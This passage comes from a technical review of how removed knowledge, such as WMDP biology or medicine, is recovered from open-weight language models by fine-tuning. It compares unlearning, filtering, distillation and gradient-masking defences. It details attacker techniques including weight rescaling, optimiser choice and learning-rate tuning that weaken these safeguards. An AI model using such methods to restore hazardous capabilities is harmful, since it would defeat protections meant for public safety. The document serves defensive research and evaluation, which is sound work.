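where L is the maximum curvature of the loss and d is the distance from the released weights to a solution. This is different from the distance back to the original model. Many settings of the weights may give a model the target ability, and an unlearned model could be far from the original but close to one of the others. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues argue that pretrained models usually start close to a solution for whatever task they are fine-tuned on.

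They therefore tried to raise L instead, by inflating some weights and adding layers that cancel the effect on the output. With enough inflation, ordinary fine-tuning failed at every learning rate they tried, while the model's scores on general tests changed by at most one percentage point. But they prove that attackers who understand the defence can undo it if they accept a larger model. A model can thus resist ordinary fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge.

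### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026), tests whether the same applies to filtering. They fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered and strongly filtered models on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and kept the other 100 for testing. Each run was a single pass of 293 updates, and they repeated it three times with the questions in a different order. They rescaled some of the models before fine-tuning.

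| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (unchanged) | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 (unchanged) | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Without rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered model. With α = 8, it did as well as the unfiltered model on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model with α = 1/24 made it learn more slowly than the unchanged filtered model, even though the unfiltered model's pretraining data included all the biology text. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues infer that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance after accounting for rescaling.

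The experiment shows that relearning speed measured with one training set-up doesn't depend only on what a model knows. It is much weaker evidence that filtering gives no protection, because the table compares a filtered model rescaled to learn faster with an unfiltered model that wasn't rescaled. An attacker could rescale either one, and the study doesn't report how fast the unfiltered model relearns at α = 8. If it also speeds up, the filtered model would still relearn more slowly.

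The held-out questions are the more important test, because the fine-tuning gives the model the answers to the others. On the held-out questions, rescaling reduced the gap from 14.7 percentage points to 6.0. With only 100 of these questions, the standard error of a score is about five points, so the remaining gap could be real or due to chance.

Some of the gain may not come from knowledge of biology. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues kept the easily guessed questions that O'Brien and colleagues had set aside. A model fine-tuned on more than a thousand questions could learn patterns such as choosing the longest option, and apply them to the remaining questions.

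The attack was also short and unusually simple. It made 293 updates on exam questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for about 10,000 steps on scientific papers, so it tests a different kind of resistance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used plain gradient descent with one learning rate, but most fine-tuning uses optimisers that adjust the step for each weight. The choice of optimiser can greatly affect how much an attack recovers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, plain gradient descent recovered nothing from an RMU model, while an adaptive optimiser with the same learning rate raised the model's extraction strength from 0.035 to 0.597.

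Adaptive optimisers should also reduce the effect of rescaling. With plain gradient descent, α = 8 makes the query matrices change 64 times more slowly, relative to their size, and the key matrices 64 times faster. An adaptive optimiser takes steps of about the same size regardless of gradient size, so these factors should be closer to 8.

Some of the apparent effect of rescaling may come from a better learning rate. In a separate experiment on a small model, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show that changing the scale of one component is exactly equivalent to changing its learning rate. Comparisons that try several rates are therefore more informative. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried five rates in an earlier study, using an adaptive optimiser. At the highest rate, the strongly filtered model needed about 126 steps to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio. At the next highest, it had not reached 60% within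 510 steps. Llama-3.1-8B models with various unlearning methods and other safeguards typically needed 20 to 66 steps at the highest rate, even though they started from lower scores.

This suggests that filtering adds some resistance, though much less than testing at a single badly chosen learning rate would indicate. The comparison is only rough because the models already differed. Rathi and Radford tuned the attack's learning rate before measuring resistance, as *DETER* later did, so a poor choice of rate is unlikely to explain the thirteenfold advantage they found for token removal over RMU. They did not test rescaled models.

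### What zero information guarantees

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also make a mathematical argument that does not depend on these runs. They show that even if a developer could prove that a released model contains no information about a subject, that proof would not guarantee that teaching the model the subject takes more than one training step.

Their example is a model with one weight, a. The input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer is y = x, and the model outputs ax. The developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. If the model never trained on the task, the weight also contains no information about any examples a filter removed. With the loss ½(ax − y)², which equals ½(a − 1)² for both inputs, the gradient at a = 0 is −1. One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, after which the model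 is always right.

A model can also retain information in its weights without relearning it any faster. In another of their examples, a model with a single weight trains for one step on an answer of 1 or −1, then for 50 steps on examples whose answer is 0. With a step size of 0.1, the weight ends at about 0.0005 or −0.0005, and its sign still reveals the answer. But if someone fine-tunes the model on the answer with the same step size, the loss takes 19 steps to fall to 0.01, exactly as many as for a model that never saw the answer. Information in the weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fast relearning.

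An experiment with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, shows how much general pretraining can help a model learn to recognise two categories of news. A pretrained model that had not been taught the categories learned them in about 75 steps, a model that had learned and then unlearned them took about 252, and a model with random weights had not learned them after 1,000. The comparison is imperfect because the first model was also much worse at recognising other categories. In one run, rescaling the unlearned model reduced the number of steps it needed to relearn the categories from 280 to 25.

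These examples are most relevant to skills that a model can nearly perform already. In the one-weight example, the input contains the answer, and the model only has to learn to pass it on. But whatever the scaling or the learning rate, fine-tuning can't supply a specific fact if the model can't infer it and neither the weights nor the attacker's training text contains it.

If a model contains no information about a topic, an attacker must supply that information, but there is no guarantee of how long the training will take. The filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles is an example of this protection. Rescaling the weights doesn't weaken it, but an imperfect filter does.

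Rescaling the weights makes relearning speed hard to predict from ΔW, and a better formula for ΔW can't fix this. A measure that ignores rescaling gives the same value to two versions of a model that relearn at different speeds. A measure that changes with rescaling, such as the relative norm, can also be misleading. For example, α = 8 and α = 1/24 both produce very large weight changes, but the first made the filtered model learn faster and the second made the unfiltered model learn more slowly. It would make more sense to predict how long an attacker needs after choosing the best scaling, optimiser and learning rate, because a developer can't change that time just by rescaling the weights before release.

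## Designing methods that resist tampering

To slow even an attacker's best attempt to recover the knowledge, developers have to remove whatever makes relearning fast. They can try computing losses at every layer or pushing the weights away from their original values. Other methods address more specific explanations for fast relearning. Unlearning may damage features that the target knowledge shares with harmless text, so that training on almost any related text can repair them. Unlearning also starts from weights that already contain the knowledge, and pretraining has by then spread it through the network.

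### Unlearning only what is specific to the target

Sondej and Yang traced fast relearning to the damage that unlearning does elsewhere in the model. They did 50 unlearning runs and attacked each resulting model with the same fine-tuning. In every run, they recorded the WMDP score when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. The attack raised the score again, but never above the recorded level, so what a model had forgotten before the wider damage began stayed forgotten. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not carry over to other models or subjects.

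They argue that a model can become less likely to name Paris as the capital of France in several ways, such as forgetting the fact or losing the general concept of a capital. In the second case, training on facts about other countries repairs the concept, and the model can name Paris again. This would explain why Deeb and Roger could restore most unlearned facts by training on different ones.

Sondej and Yang's method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), tries to keep general concepts out of the update. Over the forget set, CIR collects the output gradients g and input activations a that make up the update to each MLP matrix, and finds their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Directions that matter in many texts are unlikely to be specific to one fact, so CIR removes the strongest k of them:

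a′ = a − (a·v₁)v₁ − … − (a·v_k)v_k.

Before this step, the method removes the direction of the average activation in the same way. It processes the gradients the same way, then multiplies the resulting activations and gradients to get the update. Sondej and Yang removed 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients. Their forget loss reduces the overlap between each MLP's output and its original output to zero.

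The method needs less than three seconds of processor time per fact. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy, measured after the attack, by more than 30 times as much as circuit breakers, the better of the two methods used for comparison. Accuracy on these questions can fall by at most about 40 points before it reaches the level of guessing, so circuit breakers lowered it by no more than about one point.

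Sondej and colleagues developed this into RepSelect (June 2026), which changes each weight matrix only once:

1. Train a small adapter on the forget set for one pass, so that the model shows the unwanted knowledge or behaviour as clearly as possible.
2. Add up the gradients over the forget set without changing the original weights, then discard the adapter.
3. Find the 512 strongest directions in the summed gradient and weaken them, the strongest ones most.
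4. Change the weights by a multiple of the result.

Write σ₁, σ₂, … for the singular values of the summed gradient, from largest to smallest. RepSelect weakens the strong directions on both the input and the output side of the matrix, which together gives

new σᵢ = σ₅₁₂² / σᵢ for i up to 512.

If σ₅₁₂ is 1, a direction's strength falls from 100 to 0.01. Directions below the top 512 don't change. Because the strongest directions almost vanish and many weak ones remain, the weight change should have a high stable rank, unlike a patch.

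Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B confirm that RepSelect's update mostly avoids the strongest activation directions. Sondej and colleagues again calculated how much of a weight change falls in the top 50 of the 400 strongest directions, where an even spread would give 12.5%. The figure was 34% for a fine-tuning attack, 33% to 41% for existing unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. Existing methods and the attack therefore change the weights largely in the same directions, which makes the unlearning easy to reverse.

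The researchers tested RepSelect on three models and five targets: biology, cybersecurity, facts about famous people, animal abuse, and flattery of users. They gave each method 30 trials to find the settings that gave the lowest score after the attack. They stopped unlearning once the model's predictions on ordinary text had changed by a small fixed amount. The attack made ten passes over related text, and the researchers used the result from the pass that recovered the most. In all 15 combinations of model and target, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods.

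On biology questions, Llama-3.1-8B originally gave the correct answers an average probability of 16%. RepSelect reduced this to 1.7%, and the attack raised it only to 3.3%. One run takes 5 to 20 minutes, and the model's MMLU score stays within one or two points of the original.

The factor of 4 to 40 is partly because the other methods hardly unlearn at all under the strict limit on damage. NPO, for example, had barely lowered the probability of the biology answers even before any attack.

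The results for harmful tendencies are also less convincing. After the attack, the probability of a harmful answer about animal abuse was only about 13% lower per token than without unlearning. Sondej and colleagues point out that these reductions multiply, so a 50-token answer becomes about a thousand times less likely (0.87^50 ≈ 0.001). But that applies to one exact wording, and a model can express the same harmful advice in many ways.

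They also tried an attacker who knows how RepSelect works and fine-tunes only in the weak directions that it changes. This recovered 2.3%, compared with 3.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The lower recovery is limited reassurance, because the weak directions may just be slow to train with a standard optimiser.

### Why strong directions come back first

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a mathematical reason for this slowness. They compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. Along the strongest principal components, relearning often undid more than 90% of the change. Along the weak ones it undid much less. Their theorem relates the two:

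share recovered along direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−cVₖT),

where Vₖ is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant.

The formula can be derived from a linear model. Suppose the correct output is w·a, and unlearning has changed w by e, so the output is wrong by e·a. Gradient descent corrects w in proportion to this error times a. Averaged over many inputs, each step shrinks the part of e along direction k by a factor of 1 − ηVₖ, where η is the learning rate. After T steps, the fraction of that part remaining is (1 − ηVₖ)^T, which is close to exp(−ηVₖT) when the steps are small. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, the gradient along it is small, so the error there is corrected slowly.

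The time to reach a given level of recovery is therefore proportional to 1/Vₖ. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, relearning takes 100 times as many steps to restore the lower-variance direction to 95%. When the higher-variance direction reaches 95%, the other is only 3% restored.

Weak directions are slow to unlearn for the same reason. An ordinary unlearning method mostly changes the strong directions, because they have the largest gradients, and stops when the model no longer gives the answers. To change the weak directions enough, a method has to be designed to suppress the strong ones.

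Xiao and colleagues' result is an approximation, not a guarantee. It assumes that the weights move only a little and that the attacker's text has the same strong directions as the forget set. The proof derives the size of the relearning gradients along each direction but assumes that they lead back to the original activations. That assumption holds in the linear example but may not hold in a language model.

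The formula also describes plain gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimiser, makes each update about equally strong in all directions, so an attacker using it might restore the weak directions much sooner.

Xiao and colleagues make a second argument that doesn't depend on speed. Strong directions tend to encode what many texts have in common, so the gradients from different texts add up. The gradients for weak directions, which tend to encode details of single texts, cancel out when the attacker trains on a mixture. For facts, this may matter more than the theorem, because training on related text for longer won't supply details that the text doesn't contain.

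Their own method, Minor Component Unlearning, builds the idea into the loss. It takes the model's activation h, removes the average direction and the strongest principal components, and applies the forget loss to the remainder P(h). For RMU the forget loss becomes

‖P(h) − c·u‖²,

with u and c as before. CIR instead filters the update after the loss has produced it, so a developer can combine the two.

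Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the model on four fifths of the facts and asking about the rest. The table gives their results for WMDP-Bio. The original model scored 64.0% on WMDP-Bio and 65.1% on MMLU. "MLP loss" is the forget loss that Sondej and Yang designed for CIR.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
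| RMU, minor components | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| MLP loss | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP loss, minor components | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| MLP loss, CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP loss, CIR and minor components | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

On its own, the new method lowers accuracy after relearning by only about one point. CIR lowers it by 29 points, and adding the new method to CIR lowers it by another three. These results are valuable evidence for CIR from a separate group, but they only modestly support changing the loss. One likely reason for the new method's small effect is that restricting the loss to weak directions in the activations does not restrict the weight change to weak directions.

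The choice of directions seems to matter. For cybersecurity, CIR alone left accuracy at 37.2% after relearning. Removing the 32 strongest directions from the loss as well reduced this to 31.6%, while removing 32 random ones instead left it at 37.6%. But the method is sensitive to its settings. For biology, removing only two directions raised accuracy after relearning to 36.7%, which is worse than CIR alone.

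### Rebuilding the weights

Even the most selective edit to a finished model starts from weights that contain the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked how much this matters if the unlearning is perfect. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on only the English text. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

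When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one relearned it much faster. They had also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same predictions. It learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The two copies had the same teacher and behaved nearly the same, so the difference must come from their starting weights. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

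This is the clearest evidence that a forget loss on the output isn't enough. At best, such a loss makes the model's outputs match the reference model's exactly, and even then the old ability was easy to recover.

The experiment also suggests a remedy. A developer can unlearn the target in the usual way, then train a new network with random weights to imitate the unlearned model, a process called distillation. The loss for each token is

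loss = Σ p log(p / q),

where p is the probability that the unlearned model gives to a possible next token, q is the new model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The new model can learn only what the old one shows. If the old model has suppressed its Korean, its predictions contain very little Korean to copy.

In several of Lee, Foote and colleagues' tests, the distilled models relearned what had been removed almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The developer also doesn't have to label the whole training set. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and distillation can use unlabelled text because the unlearned model's behaviour determines what the distilled model learns.

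The new model inherits any faults of the old one. In the arithmetic experiment, the model treated with RMU still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction dropped to 62%. Training the model towards uniform predictions did much better, with 1.3% and 80%. Distillation made both models more robust, but the RMU version remained easier to attack.

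The larger problem is cost, since training a new network takes almost as much computation as pretraining. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them:

W′ = (1 − α)W + αβN.

Here W contains the unlearned weights, N contains random weights like those at the start of training, α sets how far to move towards a fresh start, and β sets the amount of noise. The weights stay the same when α = 0 and are completely random when α = β = 1. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the retain set or completed one pass through the pretraining data.

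A higher α makes the model more resistant to tampering, but the repair takes longer. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. The amount of noise mattered much less than α.

The damage alone probably erases little. In the main comparison, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so the damaged model was 0.4W plus 0.06N. The relative norm of this weight change is about 0.6, far more than ordinary unlearning produces. But if N is about as large as W, multiplying the damaged weights by 2.5 recovers W with noise only 15% as large. The knowledge must disappear mainly during the repair, when training builds a working model from a poor starting point and nothing pushes it to restore what is missing from the teacher's outputs.

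A short repair should then give less protection, and this apparently happened on a more realistic task. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion weights, to remove WMDP knowledge. They shrank all the weights by a quarter, added no noise, and distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data, compared with 20% to 35% in the small experiments. UNDO still slowed relearning, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers also suspect that the repair was too short. Nobody has yet shown that UNDO protects nearly as well as filtering in a model of practical size.

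Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. For them, distillation may still be practical, because the only extra work is the unlearning beforehand.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A developer can decide before pretraining where the model will store certain knowledge, instead of finding it afterward. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this with selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve a small part of every layer for the target subject. In their main experiment, this part is one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in the MLP.

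Text labelled as biology passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights. During training on some of the text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network normally. After pretraining, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling errors. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text also updates them more strongly than the other weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this tolerance by training small models on English and Spanish stories and then removing their ability in Spanish. In one test, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model did as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000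 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With filtering, the model would have learned Spanish from all of the unlabelled text.

To test resistance to tampering, they pretrained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then fine-tuned the models on equal parts biology and other text until their loss on biology matched that of a model trained on all the articles.

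| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Gradient masking resisted tampering seven times as long as RMU, but no longer than strict filtering. Its advantage over strict filtering is that it does less damage to knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues measured this damage by estimating how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, an ordinary model would need 38% less compute than the gradient-masked model, 7% less than the weakly filtered one and 67% less than the strictly filtered one. In general knowledge, it would need about 5% less than the gradient-masked model, whereas the filtered models did slightly better than the ordinary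 one because additional general text replaced what was filtered out.

The models are too small for tests of dangerous knowledge, so all of these results are measurements of loss on text. Gradient masking, like filtering, is also weak against a user who supplies the missing facts in the prompt.

The result also shows that a narrow weight change, though usually a sign of a superficial patch, can produce unlearning that resists fine-tuning. Deleting 64 hidden units changes each MLP matrix by a matrix of rank at most 64 and leaves more than 98% of the units unchanged. The edited model resists fine-tuning as well as a strictly filtered model does, because pretraining had already concentrated the knowledge in the deleted units.

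### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

*DETER*, a study from November 2026, asks whether active suppression can make a filtered model even harder to teach. Its target subject is medicine. A filter first removes the documents that look most medical, up to a fifth of all tokens, and catches 99% of the medical ones. Pretraining then proceeds on the rest, but after every 50 steps the procedure takes one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents:

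θ ← θ + cη∇L(F),

where η is the current learning rate and c is 5 for most of the models and 3 for the largest. Gradient ascent can wreck a finished model, but here the ordinary steps in between repair the general damage. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation. Memory use rises by a third to a half, because the optimiser has to keep separate running averages for learning and for suppression.

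The attack fine-tunes each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicts new ones as well as an unfiltered model does. The table shows how many million tokens this took, averaged over three runs. The RMU column shows the results for the filtered model after the researchers applied RMU to it.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
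| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the smallest size, suppression makes the attack take about three times as long as filtering alone does, or about twice as long if AdamW replaces Muon as the optimiser. At the largest size, the attack takes 20 times as long. Rathi and Radford found token filtering very effective, but the attack on it took only 0.23 million tokens at that size.

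Suppression seems to resist attack much better when it is done during pretraining than afterward. In a model with 521 million weights, the researchers also applied gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining, with a retain term in place of the ordinary training steps. The attack then took only 1.06 times as long as with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when suppression was done during pretraining.

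The twentyfold advantage rests on a very small figure for filtering. Each step of the attack uses 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model caught up after about two and a half steps, or some 50 passages of text, while the suppressed model needed only about 51 steps. If the filtered model had taken one more step, the factor would fall from 20 to about 15; with one step fewer, it would rise to about 34. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 305 million tokens, and Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens to recover.

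Fifty passages are too few to teach a model medicine. Before the attack, the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed papers was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. Both models had trained on educational web pages, so a few training steps could close the gap by getting the filtered model used to the style of research papers, without teaching it any medicine.

The results on medical questions support this. At 521 million weights, the filtered model's loss on the correct answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before the attack. When the filtered model reached the target on PubMed papers, the difference had grown to 1.54, so it had caught up at predicting papers but become slightly worse at answering questions.

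Shilov and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia and also used Wikipedia for the attack, so the models had no new style to learn. Recovery took 92 million tokens, about two thirds of all the biology text in the training data. That is closer to the amount of text needed to teach a subject from the beginning, and it shows that how much training an attack needs depends heavily on what counts as recovery.

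The longer attacks in *DETER* are therefore more informative than the point at which a model reaches the target. The researchers continued fine-tuning the largest models for up to 16 million tokens. The suppressed model stayed behind the filtered one on medical questions throughout, so suppression added some protection. But by the end, the suppressed model did no worse than a model pretrained with token filtering, so suppression no longer had an advantage over token filtering.

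It's also unclear why the suppressed models are slow to learn. Suppression may remove medical knowledge that slipped through the filter, or it may leave the weights in a state that slows any training on medicine. In the second case, Rosati and colleagues' experiments suggest that an attacker might speed up the training by rescaling the weights or choosing a different optimiser. The researchers propose examining the models' internal representations to find out.

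### What the designs share and how to test them

All five designs are meant to avoid releasing a model with damage that training on ordinary text can repair. RepSelect and Minor Component Unlearning avoid changing the shared features that such training would restore. In distillation and *DETER*, further training repairs the shared features before release. In selective gradient masking, the rest of the network learns from the start to work without the reserved weights.

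*DETER* shows that a model can appear to have forgotten far more without resisting an attack any better. In a model with 113 million weights, letting learning and suppression share the optimiser's running averages raised the loss on PubMed papers by 10.99 compared with an unfiltered model. Keeping the averages separate raised it by only 0.47. But the attack took 1.62 times as long as with filtering alone when the averages were shared, and 1.66 times as long when they were separate, because nearly all the extra forgetting vanished within the first few steps. A developer who looked only at the loss before the attack would have chosen the slightly less resistant version.

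Researchers have to attack a method to find out how well it resists tampering, and the result depends on several choices. The simplest is the learning rate. Lee, Foote and colleagues attacked each model at several rates and, at each number of steps, used the rate that had recovered the most. *DETER* searched for the fastest rate separately for each model and checked that the next higher and next lower rates were slower or failed.

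The attacker's choice of optimiser also affects how strong a defence looks. *DETER* trained its main models with Muon, and attacking them with AdamW was slower than with Muon. Testing only with AdamW, the most common choice, would have made all the defences look stronger. A fair test should include the optimiser from pretraining and at least one other, and should also try rescaling the weights.

Researchers should test attacks with a wide range of budgets, because the ranking of two methods can change as an attack goes on. The attack on RepSelect's biology models used 282 short texts, which is enough to reveal hidden facts that come back easily, but it is weak evidence of how the models would hold up against an attacker with thousands of papers. Both small and large attacks are needed, and each should be followed by tests of what the model can do with the subject, not only how well it predicts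 text about it.

After unlearning with RepSelect, fine-tuning raised the probability of correct biology answers from 1.7% to 3.3%. Some of that gain may have been knowledge still hidden in the model, and some may have been what any model would learn from related text. Running the same attack on a model pretrained on filtered data would provide a baseline to help separate the two.

| Method | Largest model tested | Filtered model for comparison |
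|---|---|---|
| RepSelect | 15.7 billion weights | No |
| Minor Component Unlearning | 9 billion | No |
| UNDO | About 2 billion | Only in the small experiments |
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion | Yes |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | Yes |

The two methods tested on the most realistic models were not compared with the baseline, and the two that act during pretraining were compared with it only on models far smaller than those in everyday use. The *Deep Ignorance* models could fill part of this gap. Someone could apply RepSelect to the unfiltered model of 6.9 billion weights, then attack the edited model and a filtered one with the same texts, optimisers and learning rates. This would take little computation compared with pretraining and would show whether editing a finished model can come close to filtering.
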